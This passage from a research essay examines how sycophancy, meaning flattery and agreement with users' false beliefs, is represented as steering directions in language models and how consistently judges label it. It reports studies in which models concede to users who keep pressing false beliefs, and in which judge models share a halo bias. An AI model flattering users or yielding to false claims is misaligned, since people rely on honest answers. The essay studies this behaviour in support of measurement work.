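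The direction for each behaviour is the main direction shared by nine difference-of-means vectors, one from each dataset. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, an angle of 86 degrees, and rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. Four other models showed the same pattern.

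Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models along each direction, adding the directions for sycophantic agreement and praise and subtracting the one for genuine agreement. The table gives the average changes over all layers, in percentage points. Steering counts as selective at a layer if it changes the target behaviour by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as any other.

| Model | Direction | Change in the target | Largest change in another behaviour | Layers with selective steering |
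|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
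| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

The effects were smaller on harder questions. On 2,451 questions about common misconceptions, adding the sycophantic-agreement direction in Qwen3-30B raised sycophantic agreement by 2.9 points and genuine agreement by 0.1. In conversations where a user keeps pressing a false belief, adding this direction made the model concede 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement direction. But the two directions had similar effects on how many times the model changed its position, with an increase of 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement.

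### Separate behaviours or two ingredients

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophancy consists of several distinct behaviours. The evidence that praise is distinct is strong within these datasets, but a simpler account also fits the two kinds of agreement. The calculation below is ours, not the study's.

Suppose the model tracks only whether its answer agrees with the user and whether the answer is true, along two perpendicular axes. Agreeing answers sit at 1 on the first axis and disagreeing ones at −1, while true answers sit at $r$ on the second axis and false ones at $-r$. If all four combinations are equally common, subtracting the average of all other texts gives a direction proportional to $(1, -r)$ for sycophantic agreement and $(1, r)$ for genuine agreement. The cosine between them is

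$$\cos\theta = \frac{1 - r^2}{1 + r^2}$$

A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to $r = 0.07$, and a cosine of 0.07 to $r = 0.93$. So the directions would separate this way if the model represented agreement in its early layers and the truth of the answer in later ones. This would also explain the selective steering. Adding $(1, -r)$ pushes the model towards agreeing and towards false answers. Both pushes favour the user's claim when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement hardly changes.

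Whichever account is right, raters who define sycophancy differently would get different directions. Under the simple account, a judge who marks all agreement as sycophantic gets the direction $(1, 0)$. The angle between this direction and that of a judge who marks only false agreement is 4 degrees in the early layers and 43 degrees at layer 25. Neither judge's definition changes between layers, so the cosine depends on both the definitions and what the model represents at the layer where researchers compute it.

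Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't try to separate sycophantic praise from deserved praise, because there is no objective standard for telling them apart. Raters are most likely to disagree about these cases.

### Three dimensions in people's ratings

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, used people's ratings of chatbots to look for the parts that make up sycophancy. They drew up nine possible facets, including hedging, deference to authority and insincerity, based on dictionary definitions and earlier research, and wrote 30 statements about them. Each participant read one conversation and rated the chatbot on every statement.

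The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. The first sample, of 291 people, pointed to three factors. They dropped statements that fitted no single factor well, along with those about sincerity, which behaved inconsistently. A second sample of 291 people rated 16 statements, some of them brought back from the original list, and the researchers reduced these to eight:

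- uncritical agreement, with three statements, such as "Supported A's viewpoint"
- obsequiousness, with three, such as "Showed excessive flattery"
- excitement, with two, such as "Appeared excited to engage with A"

In a third sample, of 295 people, three correlated factors fitted the ratings significantly better than one, but a general factor still accounted for 61 to 70% of the variance in the total score. People's ratings therefore support treating sycophancy either as a single trait or as three related ones, depending on how much detail a researcher needs.

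Ratings for uncritical agreement and obsequiousness had correlations of 0.61 and 0.49 in the last two samples, although the directions for agreement and praise in language models are nearly perpendicular. Much of this difference comes from the texts, which were conversations with chatbots instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user, so the two properties usually appeared together. Using the published averages and standard deviations, and assuming equal groups, we estimate that the correlation among conversations with the same instructions was only 0.2 to 0.3. A judge that looks for agreement and one that looks for flattery could therefore get similar directions from these conversations but very different ones from texts that vary the two properties separately.

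### When judge models agree with each other but not with people

Judge models may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement is not necessarily a sign of a shared criterion. Many of them were trained on similar web text, and some on each other's output. A limited search found no study of how much shared training data raises the cosine between judges' directions. The flattery labels described earlier are indirect evidence of such an effect, since judge models agreed with each other much more than with people.

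Rehani and colleagues had three judge models (a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini) apply the eight statements to all 838 conversations in the collection. The table shows how much higher each group scored the flattering chatbots than the challenging ones, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Part of the scale | Gap for people, in two samples | Gap for the three judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 1.76 and 1.19 | 2.24 to 2.55 |
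| Obsequiousness | 1.65 and 1.27 | 1.97 to 2.45 |
| Excitement | 0.42 and 0.40 | 1.85 to 2.21 |

People rated the flattering chatbots only slightly more excited than the others. All three models rated them far more excited, and the gap was almost as large as the one for obsequiousness. This looks like a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects every separate rating. If so, the models' labels for excitement would yield directions close to each other and to their directions for obsequiousness, while people's labels would not. The comparison isn't exact, because people read only some of the conversations, and Rehani and colleagues didn't test how well the models agreed on individual conversations.

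### Judges can agree on a mixture

Judges may also agree because they all label the same mixture of behaviours as one trait. Suppose two judges mark the same texts as sycophantic, half containing false agreement and half containing praise, and the directions for these two behaviours are perpendicular and equal in length. Both judges' labels then give the same direction, 45 degrees from that of each behaviour, so the cosine between the judges' directions is 1. Steering with this direction would affect both behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues give a similar explanation for why earlier studies could steer sycophancy as a single trait.

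In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) put the model Gemma 2 in 948 situations with social pressure and prompted it to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Two judge models' sycophancy scores for the responses correlated at 0.95, but the judges identified the motive from the text correctly only about 58% of the time. A linear probe of the model's activations distinguished the motives perfectly from layer 14 onward.

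Part of that success may be trivial, because each motive had its own prompt, which the probe could have detected. When the situation alone suggested the motive, probes at layer 18 were still right 96.7% of the time, though those situations also differed in wording. Jain and colleagues found that the three motives share one dominant direction and differ only in smaller components. Judges who score overall sycophancy would probably all find the shared direction.

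Whether this makes sycophancy badly defined is debatable. People lie out of kindness, greed or fear, and the word "lie" is clear enough without separating those motives. The mixture becomes a problem if the parts need different treatment, such as when a developer wants to reduce flattery without making the model less polite.

Empathy may be a clearer case, because some of its parts conflict. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used replies to people seeking emotional support. Human annotators had labelled the replies for acknowledging the person's feelings, interpreting their situation, and exploring it with questions. For each of these, the paper took 100 replies with it and 100 without it, and computed the difference of means in three open models.

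| Pair of directions at layer 15 | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Feelings and questions | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Feelings and interpretation | −0.32 to −0.25 |
| Questions and interpretation | −0.53 to −0.45 |

Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards questions raised its score for questions by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered its score for acknowledging feelings by 0.23. A rater who thinks of empathy as asking questions and one who thinks of it as interpretation would get partly opposite directions.

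Raters who value acknowledging feelings, questions and interpretation equally would agree with each other, but their shared direction would represent the three unevenly. If the three directions have equal length and the raters' direction is their sum, its cosine would be 0.61 to 0.66 with acknowledging feelings, 0.44 to 0.51 with questions and only 0.17 to 0.20 with interpretation. The negative cosines may partly reflect the data, since a short reply that asks a question has less room for an interpretation. Ha and colleagues report no split-half cosines, so we also can't tell how noisy the directions are.

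### Low agreement has several causes too

A low cosine doesn't prove that a trait is badly defined, because small samples or a curved representation can also lower it. Raters can give very different scores while following the same definition. Ha and colleagues scored their models' replies with classifiers trained on the human labels and with GPT-5-mini, which followed the original annotation instructions. For the trait "interpretation", the unsteered replies averaged 0.16 to 0.46 out of 2 from the classifier and 1.75 to 1.88 from GPT-5-mini. Strong steering raised the classifier's score by 0.47 to 1.36 but changed GPT-5-mini's by no more than 0.15. Because GPT-5-mini's scores were already near the top of the scale, they can't show whether it was only more lenient or was measuring something else.

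### Reliability and validity

Psychologists separate two questions that the argument runs together. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, apply this distinction to personality tests for language models. Reliability is how consistent and dependable a test's measurements are. Construct validity is whether the test measures what it is meant to measure, and they assess it in three ways:

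- convergent validity: the test correlates with other measures of the same trait
- discriminant validity: it correlates much less with measures of other traits
- criterion validity: it predicts outcomes that the trait should affect

A test has to be reliable to be valid, because a measure dominated by noise can't track anything, but a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. If two judges both score sycophancy by counting exclamation marks, their scores will agree perfectly and their directions will have a cosine of 1, but those directions will represent exclamation marks rather than sycophancy.

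Agreement between similar judges is mostly evidence of reliability. Agreement counts towards convergent validity only if the judges reach their labels in different ways, as a language model and a group of people might. It provides no evidence of discriminant validity, since it involves only one trait. The cosines of 0.93 to 0.99 between two judges' directions in OLMo-3-7B have this limitation.

### Several traits and several judges

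In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait–multimethod design, which tests for both kinds of validity. Researchers measure several traits by several methods and correlate every measurement with every other. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and more strongly than measurements of different traits, even those made by the same method. If different traits measured by one method correlate more strongly, the method influences the scores more than the traits do.

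*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used this design on language models playing 75 well-known people and fictional characters. It measured six personality traits with a self-report questionnaire, multiple-choice scenarios with fixed scores, and open-ended answers scored by a judge model. Its methods are therefore response formats rather than judges, but the logic is the same.

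Correlations for the same trait across methods averaged 0.73 and were significantly above zero in 99% of the 360 tests. But they exceeded the correlations between different traits measured by different methods in only 79% of tests, and those between different traits measured by the same method in 71%. All three conditions held in 68%. In two further datasets, with personas inferred from ordinary users' chats, same-trait correlations averaged 0.69 and 0.61, and all three conditions held in 75% and 63% of tests.

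Most of the failures were in a few traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test in all three datasets. Creative imagination was the weakest trait for the well-known characters, where it exceeded other traits measured by the same method in only 18% of tests. In the chat datasets, creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the weakest. Both belong to the broader dimension of open-mindedness, so the methods may have had trouble telling them apart.

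The results depended on the material as well as the trait. For the well-known characters, the correlation between self-report and scenarios for creative imagination was 0.91 when the prompt stated the character's traits outright, but 0.48 to 0.59 when it didn't. Because the definition of creative imagination was the same in both cases, the low correlations probably reflect how little the prompts revealed about the characters' imagination.

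### Filling the table with cosines

Researchers can apply the design to trait directions by treating each judge as a method and replacing the correlations with cosines. Two judges could label the same texts for false agreement and for praise, and the labels would define the classes. This gives four directions, one for each judge and trait. The table below shows their cosines, using invented numbers, with split-half cosines on the diagonal.

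| | A: false agreement | A: praise | B: false agreement | B: praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: false agreement** | 0.90 | | | |
| **Judge A: praise** | 0.55 | 0.88 | | |
| **Judge B: false agreement** | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | |
| **Judge B: praise** | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

False agreement passes because the two judges' directions for it have a cosine of 0.80, higher than any cosine between different traits. Praise fails because the judges' praise directions have a cosine of only 0.45, lower than the cosine between praise and false agreement within either judge (0.55 and 0.50). The judges' praise labels seem to reflect different overall impressions of sycophancy. All four split-half cosines are above 0.8, so noise can't explain the failure.

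The texts need to vary false agreement and praise separately. As in other comparisons of directions, researchers should use a different half of the questions for each direction and separate negative texts for each trait. The judges should include people or models from different developers, or a bias that all the judges share will look like convergent validity.

The same table could compare contrast prompts or elicitation formats instead of judges. If the evil direction from dialogues resembled the impoliteness direction from dialogues more than the evil direction from stories, the format would influence the direction more than the trait does.

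The last table lists what researchers can infer from different patterns of agreement. "High" means high after correcting for noise and clearly above the cosines between different traits. Split-half cosines are the exception and need only be high. The table applies when the labels define the classes, because judges who only filter texts will nearly always agree.

| Same judge, new samples | Different judges | Different prompts | What researchers can infer |
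|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Any | The samples are too small or the model doesn't represent the trait along one line. The comparison can't show how well defined the trait is. |
| High | High | High | The judges label the same property in different kinds of text. It may still be a mixture, or a bias they share. |
| High | High | Low | The judges agree, but the property they label takes a different form in each kind of text. |
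| High | Low | High | The judges probably use different criteria, unless the trait is curved and they differ in strictness. |
| High | Low | Low | The description probably covers several behaviours. Researchers should define these separately and test each one. |
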